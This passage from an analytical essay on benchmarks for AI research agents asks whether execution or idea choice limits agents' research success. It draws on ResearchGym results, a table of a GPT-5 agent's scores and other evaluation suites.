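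The benchmark supports the first premise. Producing the 135 submissions took 1,943 hours, or about 14 hours each, but grading them took only 63 hours, or about 28 minutes each. The time-consuming human work came earlier, when the scientists chose directions and corrected the rubrics. Designers can therefore grade open problems fairly quickly once experts have written down what success looks like.

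It also shows that the second premise is wrong if it requires a known answer. About half the problems have no single number to improve. In one, the agent must find how much noise in a quantum computer a method can tolerate before its results become wrong. In another, it must find where a theory of plasma stops matching detailed simulations. The agent has to work out which experiments would answer such a question, so the benchmark tests experiment design in a way that MLE-bench does not.

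The third premise holds in a weaker form. Lee and colleagues say they made grading reliable by having the scientists pick one direction from an unlimited range of possible research, then set conditions for success within it. The designers therefore do the problem selection and most of the problem framing. A rubric can replace a known answer, but someone still has to decide the project's purpose before the agent begins.

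TASTE, rTaste and IdeaTaste avoid this restriction by grading the choice of problem directly, using expert preferences, AI judges or later papers as the standard. They show that this can be done at a reasonable cost. But their standards are easier to dispute than a test score, which is probably one reason such benchmarks arrived later.

### From execution scores to research ability

If most suites test execution, a high score may be weak evidence of ability at research as a whole. The best defence of these suites is that execution is where projects fail. Suppose an agent chooses a good problem half the time, designs a good experiment half the time, and executes it successfully 20% of the time. If these chances are independent, 5% of its projects succeed. Raising its success at execution to 95% would raise that figure to about 24%, with no improvement in its choices or designs. For such an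 agent, a test of execution would measure the stage that most limits its success.

Garikaparthi and colleagues tested whether weak ideas or weak execution limited their GPT-5 agent. They gave it a short description of the main idea behind each missing method, without code or settings. The table shows the agent's results as a share of the published method's score.

| Task | Average of three normal runs | Best of three normal runs | With the idea supplied |
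|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories of images | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Splitting materials science text | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Searching images and text | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Explaining time series predictions | 0.64 | 1.07 | No valid result |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

On the first two tasks, the agent implemented the idea but did worse than the older methods it was meant to beat. It did much worse on the reinforcement learning task, where the supplied idea was to generate artificial experiences for a learning program to practise on. The agent described the plan correctly, but its generator never produced any experiences, and its final score was about 2% of the published one. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution is a bigger bottleneck than ideation.

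This is less clear from their numbers than they suggest. The results with a supplied idea seem to come from one run per task, so they should be compared with the average normal run, not the best of three. By that comparison, supplying an idea helped on three tasks and hurt on two, and the overall average rose from 0.39 to 0.53. There were too few runs, and they varied too much, to show which weakness was greater.

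Other evidence from ResearchGym suggests that the agents' ideas were weak. More than 20 attempts at learning new categories of images all used the same basic recipe of small trainable additions to the model and a penalty for changing what it had already learned. On the materials science task, the original researchers had collected thousands of documents and trained a model on them, but the agents always wrote rules for matching patterns in text. Executing those ideas better would not have led the agents to the researchers' approach.

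Evidence from newer models is also divided. InnovationEval suggests that execution remains a bottleneck, but the papers in the shadow evaluations failed mainly because of poor experiments and unsupported conclusions. The difference may come from the tasks, since inventing a training method needs much more delicate engineering than testing a claim about an existing model.

"Execution" also covers several skills, and a high score on one may not carry over to another. In one ResearchGym run, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 started a training job that crashed. The job's log stopped changing at 12:57 p.m. The agent checked the log at least six times that evening and noticed that it was stuck, but decided that the output was probably just delayed. A benchmark that grades only code, such as PaperBench Code-Dev, could not detect this mistake. In ARE-bench, the best and worst models were 37.4 percentage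 points apart on execution but only 15.0 points apart on preparing data and environments.

The bottleneck defence therefore works better for low scores than for high ones. An agent that cannot get experiments to run cannot do experimental research, however good its ideas are. As execution scores rise, they predict success less well, because more of the remaining failures come from stages the benchmark supplies or leaves open. In the example above, an agent that successfully executes 95% of its projects still fails at three quarters of them.

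A high execution score is better evidence that an agent would be useful to a researcher who chooses the problem and checks the conclusions herself, because she does much of the work that the benchmark's designers did. The agent may still fail, though. Into the Unknown divides the work similarly, with a scientist choosing the direction and stating the conditions for success, and no agent met all of those conditions.
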